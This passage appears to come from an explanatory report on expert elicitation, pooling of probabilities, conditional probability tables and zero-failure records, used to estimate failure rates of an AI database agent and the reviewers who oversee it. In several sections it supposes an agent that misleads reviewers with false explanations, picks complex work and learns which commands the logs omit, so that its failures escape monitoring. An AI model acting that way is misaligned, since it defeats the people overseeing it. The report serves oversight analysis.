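IDEA usually averages the experts' lowest values, best guesses and highest values separately, which can hide disagreement. If one expert says 1 to 3 breaches and another says 7 to 9, the averaged range is 4 to 6, which neither believes. Averaging their full probability distributions would keep both possibilities. Hemming and colleagues cite two large comparisons in which averaging distributions did better, but they keep the simpler method because participants understand it and it needs no assumptions about the shape of the distributions.

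SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, ends with one distribution that the whole group accepts. Each expert first writes down a range outside which the true value would be very surprising. The facilitator tests this range by asking the expert to imagine a report that the value lies just outside it. If the expert would believe the report, the range is too narrow. Each expert then gives a median, which they think the true value is equally likely to exceed or fall below, and usually quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts.

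The facilitator reveals these answers and leads a discussion. The experts will still disagree afterwards, so the facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. O'Hagan says that, in his experience, groups have always been able to agree on this. He asks for the probabilities the observer would give to the quantity exceeding each of three chosen values, because a group asked for another median tends to haggle over the medians its members gave earlier. Software then fits a curve to the answers, and the experts check it.

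SHELF produces a distribution for a quantity, so an overseer would use it to estimate a failure rate rather than the probability of a single failure. Its weakness is the pressure to agree. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) warns that seeking consensus can make the final distribution artificially narrow. O'Hagan has the facilitator check for this by comparing the group's uncertainty with the spread of the individual answers and asking what in the discussion justified any narrowing.

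Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not. Soares and colleagues describe a study in which experts forecast antibiotic resistance, with ten resistance rates from earlier periods used as seeds. For the database agent, seeds could come from the logs of earlier agents.

For every question the experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These create four bands, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true values. The calibration score measures how well an expert's results fit that pattern:

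Mismatch = 2 × number of seeds × sum over bands of [observed share × ln(observed share / expected share)]

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance, calculated from the mismatch using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. For example, if the true values of ten seeds fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across expert A's bands, A scores 0.83. If they fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 across expert B's bands, B scores 0.002, because six of the ten lie outside ranges that should contain nine in ten.

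An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores information, which is higher when the ranges are narrow:

Information = sum over bands of [expected share × ln(expected share / band's share of the whole scale)]

If the scale runs from 0 to 100, A's percentiles of 10, 50 and 90 give a score of 0.04, and B's of 40, 50 and 60 give 1.15. The model averages each expert's scores over the questions and multiplies the average by the expert's calibration score. If all the questions looked like this one, A would get about 94 per cent of the weight, because B's poor calibration outweighs B's narrower ranges. Analysts usually also give no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off, which they choose so that the weighted group scores best on the seeds.

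| | IDEA | SHELF | Classical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do experts discuss their estimates? | Yes, between two private rounds | Yes, before the group's judgement | No |
| Where does the final answer come from? | Usually an equal-weight average | A distribution the group agrees on | An average weighted by seed scores |
| What can go wrong? | One extreme answer can move the average | Agreement can hide uncertainty | The seeds may not resemble the real question |

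The last problem is serious for rare failures, because ten seed questions about ordinary quantities do not show whether an expert can tell a probability of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000.

O'Hagan says nobody can tell which procedure is the most accurate, because researchers have not randomly assigned enough real experts to each one. A review of guidelines, *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making*, found little empirical evidence for almost any of the guidelines' recommendations. Soares and colleagues suggest consensus methods when little is known about the quantity, but advise against them for deciding what further research to commission, because these methods can hide disagreement. An overseer of a new AI system often knows little about the quantity and also has to decide what research to commission. IDEA is a reasonable compromise, since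 the experts share their evidence and the analyst can still see where they differ.

### Very small probabilities

A form that offers only whole percentages cannot distinguish probabilities just above the head's break-even point of 0.002 from those just below it. Slovic and Monahan, in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, measured how much the response scale changes people's answers. They gave 191 people, mostly students, 32 descriptions of psychiatric patients and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone within three years. One group used a scale from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. The other group's scale had extra options at the low end, including 1 in 1,000, and a top option of "greater than 40%". The mean answer was 0.44 on the first scale and 0.12 on the second. Forensic clinicians showed the same effect.

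Both groups ranked the patients in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.95 between their average answers. They seem to have known which patients worried them more without having a stable number for any of them. A ranking could help the head choose which of several agents to review, but she cannot use it to determine whether one agent is above 0.002.

Experts can give odds or frequencies to avoid long strings of zeros. Renooij recommends odds for rare events and notes that a logarithmic scale makes room for very small probabilities, although people naturally think in equal steps. To give a frequency, for example how many of 10,000 such agents would fail, experts have to imagine the 10,000. Two cancer specialists in one of Renooij's examples often could not picture even 100 patients with the same rare combination of features.

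Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor found that the effect of the scale persisted when forensic clinicians judged frequencies, and also when they were taught how to make such judgements. The format also affects the person who receives the number. *Communicating Violence Risk* reports from the same research that clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital when told "20 out of 100 patients" than when told "20% likely". The head should therefore see a failure probability in more than one format before she chooses.

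Experts can also compare the failure with rare events of known frequency. Such comparisons can change answers greatly. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5 per cent. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample examples such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. The examples and the answer format changed together, so the result does not show which had more effect. It also does not show which median was closer to the truth.

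An expert can also estimate a base rate from similar events, but it is often unclear which events count as similar. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* quotes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on a Greek exit from the euro, which could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. An agent destroying a database could likewise resemble an administrator's slip, a software bug or sabotage by an employee, which happen at different rates. The analyst should ask for several comparisons and record why the expert prefers one.

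Splitting a rare event into likelier steps keeps each answer in a range people can handle. For an agent without D, an expert might reason as follows:

- Someone gives the agent credentials that allow it to delete records: 0.1.
- Given that, it receives an instruction it could misread as a request to delete them: 0.05.
- Given both, it issues the command without asking first: 0.1.

The product is 0.0005, the figure in the example. Each probability must assume that the earlier steps have happened. Errors also multiply, so an expert who gives twice the true probability for all three steps gets a result eight times too high. O'Hagan used a similar method in the health workshop. He split the number of illnesses into a current rate, a change in that rate and a population, and asked the experts only about the change. None of those quantities was a rare event, so his case does not show that a chain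 of small steps gives better answers than a direct question.

Experts may also answer a conditional question backwards. Renooij warns that people who do not know the notation P(A | B), the probability of A given B, easily confuse its two sides. In the example, the probability of failure given D is 0.10, but the probability of D given a failure is 0.80, because most failures come from agents with D. If an expert gave 0.80 instead of 0.10, the calculated overall probability of failure would rise from 0.00249 to 0.0165. A related experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows how easily people ignore how common something is. They told people that a man came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and described him in terms that revealed nothing about his job. The median estimate of the probability that he was an engineer was 50 per cent, when it should have been 30.

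The analyst can catch many reversals by asking how likely an agent with D is to fail, and later asking how likely it is that an agent known to have failed had D. Bayes' rule links the two answers, so if they conflict greatly, the expert should review them.

### Combining answers that disagree

Suppose three experts estimate the database agent's overall probability of failure directly, and after discussion they still say 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.03. Pooling combines these estimates into one number. The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by three. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root. The median is the middle estimate.

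| Pooling rule | Probability of failure | Expected loss, routine monitoring | Expected loss, full review | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.0104 | 7.3 | 3.1 | Full review |
| Geometric mean | 0.0014 | 1.0 | 1.3 | Routine monitoring |
| Median | 0.001 | 0.7 | 1.2 | Routine monitoring |

Holding the agent back results in a loss of 5 units under every pooling rule, so it is never the best choice here. The experts' answers are the same in every row, so the choice depends only on the pooling rule.

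The arithmetic mean is right if the head thinks that one of the experts has the correct probability and that each is equally likely to be right. Her probability of failure is then the average of theirs. Under this rule, a warning from a single expert still counts, which matters when the harm is severe. But about 96 per cent of the total here comes from one expert, so if that expert misunderstood the definition of failure, the mistake determines the outcome.

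The argument for the geometric mean is that people tend to misjudge small probabilities by a multiplicative factor. An expert might as easily be ten times too high as ten times too low, and the geometric mean cancels these two errors. Averaging odds in the same way gives almost the same answer here, and has the advantage that the analyst can pool the experts' probabilities before or after updating them on new evidence and get the same result. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters unless the analyst also gives more weight to the experts who had assigned the evidence a higher probability. For example, if the evidence is ten times as likely when the agent is going to fail as when it is not, pooling first gives 0.095 and updating first without this reweighting gives 0.082.

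However, the geometric mean is very sensitive to low answers. If the most optimistic expert said 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the geometric mean would fall from 0.0014 to 0.0003, while the arithmetic mean would barely change. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts said.

The median protects against a single extreme answer in either direction. In the starfish example, it would have been at or below 0.50 even before the discussion. But it ignores how far the other answers are from it. The most worried expert here could say 0.03 or 0.9 and the median would still be 0.001, even if that expert were the only one to have seen the relevant test.

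O'Hagan cites a proof by Simon French that no fixed pooling rule can satisfy both of two reasonable consistency conditions. He also points out that a pooled distribution may not represent any actual person's beliefs. Choosing a rule is therefore itself a judgement, and the analyst should make it before seeing the experts' answers. Otherwise, someone who prefers routine monitoring can pick the geometric mean afterwards.

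More discussion may not remove the disagreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists and skilled general forecasters exchange arguments about threats to humanity for four months, and neither group changed the other's views much. The differences can also be far larger than in the database example. In a survey shown in titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, AI experts' probabilities of human extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. An average of such answers is a very poor summary of what the experts believe.

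The analyst can instead show the head what each expert's answer would mean for her choice. Hemming and colleagues also recommend reporting the individual final estimates alongside the average.

| Probability of failure | Routine monitoring | Full review | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.07 | 1.02 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 5 |
| 0.03 | 21 | 7 | 5 |

Routine monitoring is the best choice under two of the three experts' numbers, and holding the agent back is best under the third's. Full review is not the best choice under any of them, but it is a hedge. Its loss is at most 2 units more than that of the best choice in any row, while the loss from routine monitoring could be 16 units more.

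The spread of estimates does not settle the head's choice, but it lets her ask how much weight to give the most worried expert, which is more useful than asking which mean to use. If she splits the remaining weight equally between the other two experts, full review has the lowest expected loss whenever the most worried expert gets between about 5 and 66 per cent of the weight. To decide whether that expert's view deserves at least 5 per cent, she can read the expert's recorded reasons and ask the other two what they think of them.

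## How are large probability tables filled from a few judgements?

The database example needs only a few probabilities because each event in it depends on one or two others. An event with n yes-or-no causes needs a table with 2^n rows. At 20 questions a day, the most that Hemming and colleagues recommend, the 1,024 rows for ten causes would take more than 51 days. Tables grow even faster when causes have more than two states. If an event and its three causes have five states each, the table has 125 rows. Each row needs four probabilities, since the fifth follows from the others, so the whole table needs 500.

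Analysts avoid asking experts for most of the probabilities in the table by assuming a rule for how the causes combine. The experts answer a few questions, and a formula based on the rule fills in the rest. Those values can be wrong if the causes don't combine that way, so the analyst has to know what each formula assumes.

### Causes that act separately

Suppose the company wants to know how likely a reviewer is to miss a harmful command. The experts name three possible causes: the reviewer is overloaded, the work is too complex to check, or the agent gives a misleading explanation of its actions.

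An OR connector in a fault tree makes the outcome certain if any cause is present, whereas a noisy-OR gives each cause only a chance of producing the outcome. The reviewer catches the command only if none of the causes present produces a miss, so the formula multiplies each present cause's chance of not producing a miss. A further probability, the leak, covers all the causes the experts did not list, and the formula treats it as always present.

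P(miss) = 1 − (1 − leak) × product over the causes present of (1 − probability that the cause produces a miss)

Four probabilities are enough to fill the whole table. Suppose they are 0.3 for overload, 0.5 for complexity, 0.4 for a misleading explanation and 0.1 for the leak. With all three problems present, the probability of a miss is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.811.

| Overloaded | Too complex | Misleading explanation | Probability of a miss |
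|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.100 |
| yes | no | no | 0.370 |
| no | yes | no | 0.550 |
| no | no | yes | 0.460 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.685 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.622 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.730 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.811 |

If each problem occurs in 10 per cent of failures, independently of the others, the catch probability averages 0.796, close to the 0.8 that the example uses for full review. But if an agent with the dangerous tendency D always chose complex work and gave a misleading explanation, the catch probability for its failures would drop to 0.26.

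The analyst has to be clear about whether an answer includes the leak. Someone who hears "If overload is the only one of these problems, how likely is a miss?" should say 0.37, because the unlisted causes are still there. Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, gives a formula for such answers, which divides the leak out of each one before combining them:

P(miss) = 1 − (1 − leak) × product over the causes present of ((1 − answer) / (1 − leak))

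According to the lecture slides *Building Decision Models*, the two versions are mathematically equivalent but require asking experts different questions. An analyst who puts answers that include the leak into the first formula gets 0.862 instead of 0.811 for the last row. The error can be proportionally far larger for rare events. Suppose the leak is 0.001 and the experts list ten causes that add nothing to it. They correctly answer 0.001 for each, but with all ten present the first formula gives 0.011, eleven times the correct value.

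Henrion tried noisy-OR on a network for diagnosing root disorders in apple trees. A plant pathologist had already given all eight probabilities for one event with three causes, and the formula came close to them using only four. For a symptom with more complicated causes, it used five numbers instead of 18, and its largest difference from the pathologist's own answers was 0.15. A difference that large could change the head of operations' decision, because routine monitoring would become the better choice if the catch probability under full review fell from 0.8 to 0.65.

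The evidence from other networks is mixed. *Uncertainties in conditional probability tables of discrete Bayesian Belief Networks* (Rohmer, 2020) reviews two studies by Adam Zagorecki and Marek Druzdzel. In one, people's answers were most accurate when they gave noisy-OR probabilities that included the leak. In the other, Zagorecki and Druzdzel examined three existing networks and found that noisy-MAX, the version for events with more than two states, fitted up to half of the tables in two of them. So noisy-OR questions may be easier for experts to answer, but an analyst can't assume that the model fits.

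### Causes that interact

Noisy-OR assumes that a cause has the same chance of producing a miss regardless of other conditions. Suppose the reviewers read simple commands themselves and rely on the agent's explanation only when the work is complex. A misleading explanation then matters only for complex work, so no single probability of it causing a miss is right for both simple and complex work.

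If the expert answers 0.4 with complex work in mind, the formula gives a 0.46 probability of a miss when the work is simple and the explanation misleading. The correct figure is 0.1, from the leak alone. If the expert thinks of simple work and answers 0, the formula gives 0.55 for complex work with a misleading explanation, when it should give 0.73. The second mistake is more dangerous because it understates the risk of the combination that a deceptive agent would aim for.

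In *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, Drury, Barons and Smith (2025) argue that independence is usually too strong an assumption for complex systems. They propose grouping interacting causes behind an intermediate node and assuming independence only between groups. Here, complexity and the explanation would share a small table, with a probability of 0.5 for complex work alone, 0 for a misleading explanation alone and 0.7 for both. The pair then enters the noisy-OR formula as one cause, alongside overload and the leak. This takes five numbers instead of the four for plain noisy-OR, and every row is correct. If only two of ten causes interacted, it would take 12 numbers instead of the 1,024 for a full table.

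Noisy-OR can also mislead an analyst who reasons backwards from an outcome. If a reviewer catches a harmful command in very complex work, most people would take the complexity as a further sign that she was not overloaded. Under noisy-OR, once the analyst knows that she caught the command, the complexity does not change the probability that she was overloaded. Rohmer describes a fix by Norman Fenton and others that needs one extra number. Rohmer also cites work by Steven Woudenberg and Linda van der Gaag, who found that a badly fitting noisy-OR is riskiest when its probabilities are small or when unobserved causes are very likely or very unlikely, and rare failures often meet both conditions.

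### Factors that come in degrees

Some factors, such as a reviewer's skill or available time, vary by degree. *Using Ranked Nodes to Model Qualitative Judgments in Bayesian Networks*, by Fenton, Neil and Caballero, presents the ranked nodes method for such factors. Each node has ordered states, for example five from "very low" to "very high", each covering a fifth of a hidden scale from 0 to 1. The experts choose a rule for combining the factors, give each factor a weight, and say how much the result varies when the factors are fixed. The rule sets the centre of a bell curve, cut off at 0 and 1. The area under the curve over each fifth is the probability of that state.

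The simplest rule is a weighted average:

Centre = sum of (weight × factor's value) / sum of weights

Suppose the quality of a review depends equally on skill, which is very high (0.9), and time, which is very low (0.1). The average is 0.5, or "medium". That may be too generous, since a skilled reviewer with very little time will miss a lot. Fenton and colleagues met the same problem in a software project, where an expert said that testing would be poor if either the staff or the effort fell short, although very good staff could make up for a little missing effort. For such cases they added a weighted minimum, which calculates an average for each factor, giving that factor its full weight and every other factor a weight of 1, and takes the lowest. If skill and time each have a weight of 3, the averages are 0.7 and 0.3, so the distribution is centred on 0.3, the middle of "low". With a standard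 deviation of 0.1, the review has a 68 per cent chance of being low in quality, a 16 per cent chance of being very low and a 16 per cent chance of being medium.

Experts may find it hard to say what a weight of 3 means. Laitila and Virtanen (2022) note in *Advancing construction of conditional probability tables of Bayesian networks with ranked nodes method* that analysts often find weights by trial and error. They suggest asking experts for the two most likely results when each factor is at one extreme or the other. A program then finds the rules and weights that fit those answers.

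A scale with equal steps from 0 to 1 is of little use for a failure probability, because every value of interest would fall in the lowest step. One solution is to make each step multiply the probability by a fixed factor. Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang (2014), in *Quantification of Bayesian Belief Net Relationships for HRA from Operational Event Analyses*, used such a scale for harmful actions that nuclear plant operators take deliberately because they believe them to be right, for instance after a misleading instrument reading. The network's output has five levels, and each step down divides the probability of error by about 3.7, from 1 to 0.0052. If all eight influencing factors had led directly to the output, the table would have needed 1,296 rows. Two intermediate nodes cut this to 94, which the team filled using ranked nodes. The team chose the weights partly from 26 real events, so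 the network's reasonable match to the same events does not validate it.

Functional interpolation asks experts for the extreme rows of a table and calculates the rows between them. *Bayesian Belief Networks and Human Error Quantification* (Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang, 2015) applies it to the probability of an operator's error, which depends on the quality of the controls and displays (four levels) and the complexity of the task (three levels). Experts judge only four of the table's 12 rows, the corners, where both factors are at an extreme. The five output states represent error probabilities from 0.0001 to 1, each ten times the last. A program fits a bell curve to each corner row and fills in the other rows by changing the curve's centre and width in equal steps from one corner to the next.

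With the best controls, the centre is 1.2 for the simplest tasks and 3.5 for the most complex, so a task of medium complexity gets 2.35, which corresponds to an error probability of about 0.002. Averaging the error probabilities for the simplest and most complex tasks would instead give 0.016, seven times as much. The choice of scale is therefore a substantial judgement about how complexity affects errors, but no expert has answered a question about it.

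Functional interpolation still requires experts to judge every combination of best and worst states, which is 2^n rows for n factors. If every factor is yes-or-no, those rows are the whole table, so the method saves them no judgements. Podofillini and colleagues also warn that nothing checks the interpolated rows.

A newer method, InterBeta, needs only two complete rows. In one, every factor is at its best, and in the other, every factor is at its worst. A program fits a beta distribution to each row. This is a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. For any other row, the program mixes the numbers from the two ends:

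a = W × a(best) + (1 − W) × a(worst), and the same for b

W runs from 0 for the worst row to 1 for the best. In the simplest version, W is the average of the factors' positions between worst and best. If the best row has a = 4 and b = 1, and the worst has a = 1 and b = 4, a row halfway between them, with W = 0.5, gets a = 2.5 and b = 2.5. These values give a symmetrical curve centred on 0.5.

The experts can also weight each factor, each state of each factor, or each row. *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input* (Barons, Mascaro and Hanea, 2021) tested InterBeta on two tables that experts had filled in completely, one about household food security and one about bees, and found good agreement. But only the versions with separate inputs for every row can represent factors that interact, so InterBeta saves experts the least work when the factors interact most.

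The worst row is the hardest to judge for a new AI system, because nobody has seen everything go wrong at once. *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Blomaard, Nane and Hanea, 2025) proposes a variant that lets experts choose a good row and a bad row from situations they know. In simulations, the variant often did about as well as the original method, provided the two rows led to clearly different results.

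### How well the filled-in tables match

Laitila and Virtanen count how many numbers each method needs for an event and three factors with five states each.

| Method | What the experts supply | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | Every row | 500 |
| Noisy-MAX | The effect of each cause on its own | 48 |
| Functional interpolation | Every combination of best and worst states | 32 |
| InterBeta | The best row, the worst row and a weight for each factor | 11 |
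| Ranked nodes | A rule, a weight for each factor and one measure of spread | 4 |

The rule for ranked nodes is a choice from a list, so the count leaves it out.

The study of human error is the closest established field to AI oversight, because its probabilities are small and its causes interact. In *Methods for building Conditional Probability Tables of Bayesian Belief Networks*, Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang (2016) compared five methods on two small human-error networks. The methods were functional interpolation, ranked nodes and three others that also extend a few judgements to a whole table. They checked whether each method could represent one factor that overrides the rest, such as controls so bad that an error is always likely, and also looked at combinations of factors, such as a complex task under time pressure.

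Functional interpolation had the least trouble with these patterns but needed the most judgements as the network grew. According to Rohmer's account, the three methods in which experts judge one factor at a time had difficulty with combined effects. Ranked nodes had difficulty when experts were surer about some rows than others, which makes sense because the method normally uses one spread for the whole table. The comparison did not include noisy-OR or InterBeta.

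Blomaard and colleagues included InterBeta in their comparison, and it performed best. They took tables that experts had already completed and used a computer to search for the inputs with which each method best reproduced them. On the largest table, from a network about polar bears, InterBeta with a weight for each factor needed 11 numbers, 96 per cent fewer than the full table. Its most likely state matched the experts' in 76 per cent of rows. The match was 57 per cent for ranked nodes, which needed 16 numbers, and 71 per cent for the best version of functional interpolation, which needed 32.

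These are best cases, since real experts would not choose the ideal inputs. Blomaard and colleagues suggest that short questionnaires might still work better than full ones because experts answer less carefully when they are tired, but they did not test this on experts.

Their scores are also a weak test of accuracy on rare failures. In a table for a rare failure, "no failure" is the most likely state in nearly every row, so almost any method would do well at picking the most likely state. Their other measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. InterBeta with factor weights averaged 0.13 on the polar bear table. If an expert put the probability of a failure at 0.001 and the filled-in table put it at 0.0001, that row would score only 0.0014. A table could therefore do very well on both measures even if all its failure probabilities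 were ten times too low.

The analyst can fill most of the table with a formula and ask the experts directly about the rows that matter most to the choice, preferably before they see the calculated values. Barons and colleagues describe a method by Kirsty Hassall and others that produces a draft table for experts to correct. In practice, the experts changed little, either because they had too many tables to get through or because they had no strong views.

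### Safeguards that fail together

Overseers often add a second safeguard when one is not good enough. Suppose two reviewers check every command and each misses 20 per cent of failures. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of failures get past both. But if the second reviewer misses 80 per cent of what the first missed, 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 per cent get past both. Each reviewer still misses 20 per cent overall, so their separate records would not reveal the problem. The overseer would have to give both reviewers the same planted failures and count how many they both miss.

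In the database example, the expected loss from uncaught failures with one reviewer is 0.498 units. An independent second reviewer would lower this to 0.100, so hiring one would be worth up to about 0.4 units. A second reviewer who shares most of the first one's blind spots would lower it only to 0.398, so hiring that reviewer would be worth up to about 0.1 units.

If two events are still related once the analyst knows the states of the nodes that point to them, the diagram is probably missing a shared cause. Henrion's apple-tree expert first assumed that cold damage in an orchard and reports of cold damage in the region were independent, given the weather records. Further discussion showed that he was also considering whether cold had actually damaged trees across the region. Adding that event as a node with arrows to the other two solved the problem.

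For the reviewers, the shared cause might be that the log leaves out the harmful command. Suppose this happens in 15.8 per cent of failures, and both reviewers always miss those failures. In all other cases, each misses 5 per cent independently. Each reviewer then misses 20 per cent of failures overall, and both miss 16 per cent, as before. Three reviewers who each missed 20 per cent independently would all miss the same failure only 0.8 per cent of the time, but three who rely on this log would do so 15.8 per cent of the time. Hiring more reviewers would not help, so the company would do better to fix the log. If an agent with D can learn which commands the log omits, the diagram also needs an arrow from D to the shared cause, because that agent's failures will go unrecorded more often than average.

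Reliability engineers often cannot list or measure all the shared causes, so they summarise them in one number. In the beta-factor method, β is the share of a component's failures that come from causes which disable its duplicates at the same time. If each of two similar components fails with probability q, then:

P(both fail) ≈ β × q + ((1 − β) × q)²

The two reviewers above have a β of about 0.79. Even a small β matters when the safeguards are very reliable. Suppose two automatic filters each let through one harmful command in 1,000. If they failed independently, one harmful command in a million would get past both. With a β of 0.1, about one in 10,000 would, which is a hundred times as many. Nearly all of that rate comes from the first term, so a third filter of the same kind would barely lower it.

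Engineers can estimate β from records of similar equipment. For a new AI agent, experts usually have to estimate it, and they can start by listing what the safeguards have in common. Two reviewers may read the same log, trust the same explanation from the agent and have had the same training. Two automatic monitors may run on the same AI model. The beta-factor method assumes that the safeguards are alike and that a shared cause disables all of them. For a human reviewer backed up by an automatic filter, the analyst should draw the shared causes as nodes instead, since a misleading explanation may fool the reviewer but not a filter that reads only the commands.

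## What does a record without failures show?

Once an agent has been running for a while, the head of operations has its record as well as the experts' estimates. Suppose the database agent has completed 100 quarters without a known failure. One agent would need 25 years for that, but 25 copies in different departments could do it in one. She cannot calculate the probability of a failure next quarter from the record alone, because that probability also depends on what she believed beforehand and on how many failures her staff would have noticed.

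### The rule of three

If each quarter has the same failure probability p, and the quarters are independent, the chance of n quarters without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and −ln(0.05) is 2.996. For 100 clean quarters it gives 0.03, and the exact figure is 0.0295.

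If the failure probability p were above the bound of 0.0295, a record this long without failures would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. Concluding that p is below 0.0295 with 95 per cent probability would also require a prior.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to tests in which people try to make an AI model produce harmful output. AdvBench is a public set of 520 prompts for such tests. If none produces a harmful answer, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57 per cent, or about 1 in 174. This result is good evidence against common harms but poor evidence against rare ones. A model with a true harm rate of 1 in 100 would pass the test only 0.5 per cent of the time, but one with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass 59 per cent of the time.

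### One record, three choices

Four common ways of turning 100 clean quarters into a single probability lead to three different choices when the results are compared with the head's break-even probabilities of 0.002 and 0.02.

| Method | Failure probability | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | Routine monitoring |
| Mean, starting from the Jeffreys prior | 0.00495 | Full review |
| Mean, starting from a uniform prior | 0.0098 | Full review |
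| 95 per cent upper bound | 0.0295 | Hold back |

The observed frequency is the easiest to reject, because it would also be zero after a single clean quarter.

The two means come from Bayes' rule. Both priors are beta distributions, as in InterBeta, each with its two numbers a and b. After n clean quarters:

Mean failure probability = a / (a + b + n)

The prior has the same effect as adding *a* imaginary failures and *b* imaginary clean quarters to the record. The uniform prior, with *a* = *b* = 1, treats all values of *p* as equally plausible and gives a mean of 1/102 after 100 clean quarters. The Jeffreys prior, with *a* = *b* = 0.5, gives 0.5/101. Statisticians like the Jeffreys prior because the rule behind it gives consistent results whether they work with probabilities or odds. With 100 real quarters, *b* hardly affects the mean, so the twofold difference between the means comes from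 the half an imaginary failure by which the priors differ.

People often use these priors to express ignorance, but both imply a 50 per cent chance of failure in the agent's first quarter, which nobody at the company believes.

The upper bound leads to the most cautious choice because a head who uses it acts as if one of the worst values of p compatible with the record were true. The expected loss for one quarter depends on the mean of p instead. If she wants to be more careful about severe harm, she should raise the loss assigned to an uncaught failure above 1,000 units, where other people can see and question it.

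With a longer record, the methods would eventually give the same result, but not soon enough to help her. The figure falls below 0.002 after 250 quarters without a failure with the Jeffreys prior, 499 with the uniform prior and 1,497 with the upper bound.

Using the experts' original numbers as the prior leads to routine monitoring much faster, because three clean quarters are enough to bring the mean below 0.002. The mean falls so quickly because the experts allowed only two values of p, 0.10 for an agent with the dangerous tendency D and 0.0005 for any other. They left out values such as 0.01, which would produce 100 clean quarters 37 per cent of the time.

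### Conservative Bayesian inference

Experts can rarely justify a whole prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, an expert states only their confidence in a bound, such as "I am 95 per cent sure that p is at most 0.001." The analyst then finds the prior that gives the worst result among those that fit this statement.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed the method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), after a dispute over the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Experts could not agree that its protection software would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, so the safety case was rebuilt around 1 in 1,000. Some people seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident of the first figure, they could treat the second as certain, and Bishop and colleagues worked out when that reasoning is sound.

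Take the expert who is 95 per cent sure. The worst prior puts all of that 95 per cent at 0.001, the highest value the statement allows, and the other 5 per cent at certain failure:

Worst-case mean = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05095

So the head can conclude only that the probability of failure is at most about 0.051, and she should hold the agent back. Nearly all of that figure comes from the expert's doubt. If the expert had been 95 per cent sure that p was below one in a million, the result would still have been 0.05. Strigini (2023) makes the same point about aircraft. If people are 90 per cent confident in an argument that the risk per flight is tiny, the risk when flights begin could still be as high as about 0.1.

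Clean quarters help a great deal, because an agent that was certain to fail could not have had even one. The worst prior now has to put the 5 per cent at some lower value, z. If z is high, the clean record makes it very improbable, and if z is low, it adds little to the mean. After 100 clean quarters, the mean is:

[0.95 × 0.999^100 × 0.001 + 0.05 × (1 − z)^100 × z] / [0.95 × 0.999^100 + 0.05 × (1 − z)^100]

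Trying different values of z finds the worst case.

| z | Chance of 100 clean quarters at this z | Mean failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.61 | 0.00114 |
| 0.011 | 0.33 | 0.00119 |
| 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.00115 |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00108 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.00100 |

The mean is highest, at about 0.0012, when z is about 0.011. As a check, the same formula gives 0.000689 for an expert who is 95 per cent sure that p is at most 0.0005, which matches the value Bishop and colleagues publish for 100 clean trials.

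The head's best choice changes early. One clean quarter lowers the bound from 0.051 to 0.014, so she can move from holding back to full review. After 19 clean quarters the bound is below 0.002, and routine monitoring is enough. By 100 quarters the expert's exact initial confidence matters much less. For an expert who was only 80 per cent sure, the bound would have fallen from 0.2 to 0.0018.

The expert still has to justify some confidence, and could do so from the developer's history. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if someone starts from ignorance and a method has succeeded n times out of n, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 95 per cent, a developer would need 18 earlier agents, all similar to this one and all known to have had a failure probability of at most 0.001,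 which few developers of AI agents could show.

However long the clean record, the bound never falls below the expert's original 0.001 unless the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults. Bishop and colleagues think an expert might defend such a belief about very simple software with formal proofs of correctness, but an AI agent is not software of that kind. The bound also applies only to the next quarter. The prior that is worst for one quarter may not be the worst for the next ten, so a decision covering a longer period needs its own calculation.

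### Failures that nobody noticed

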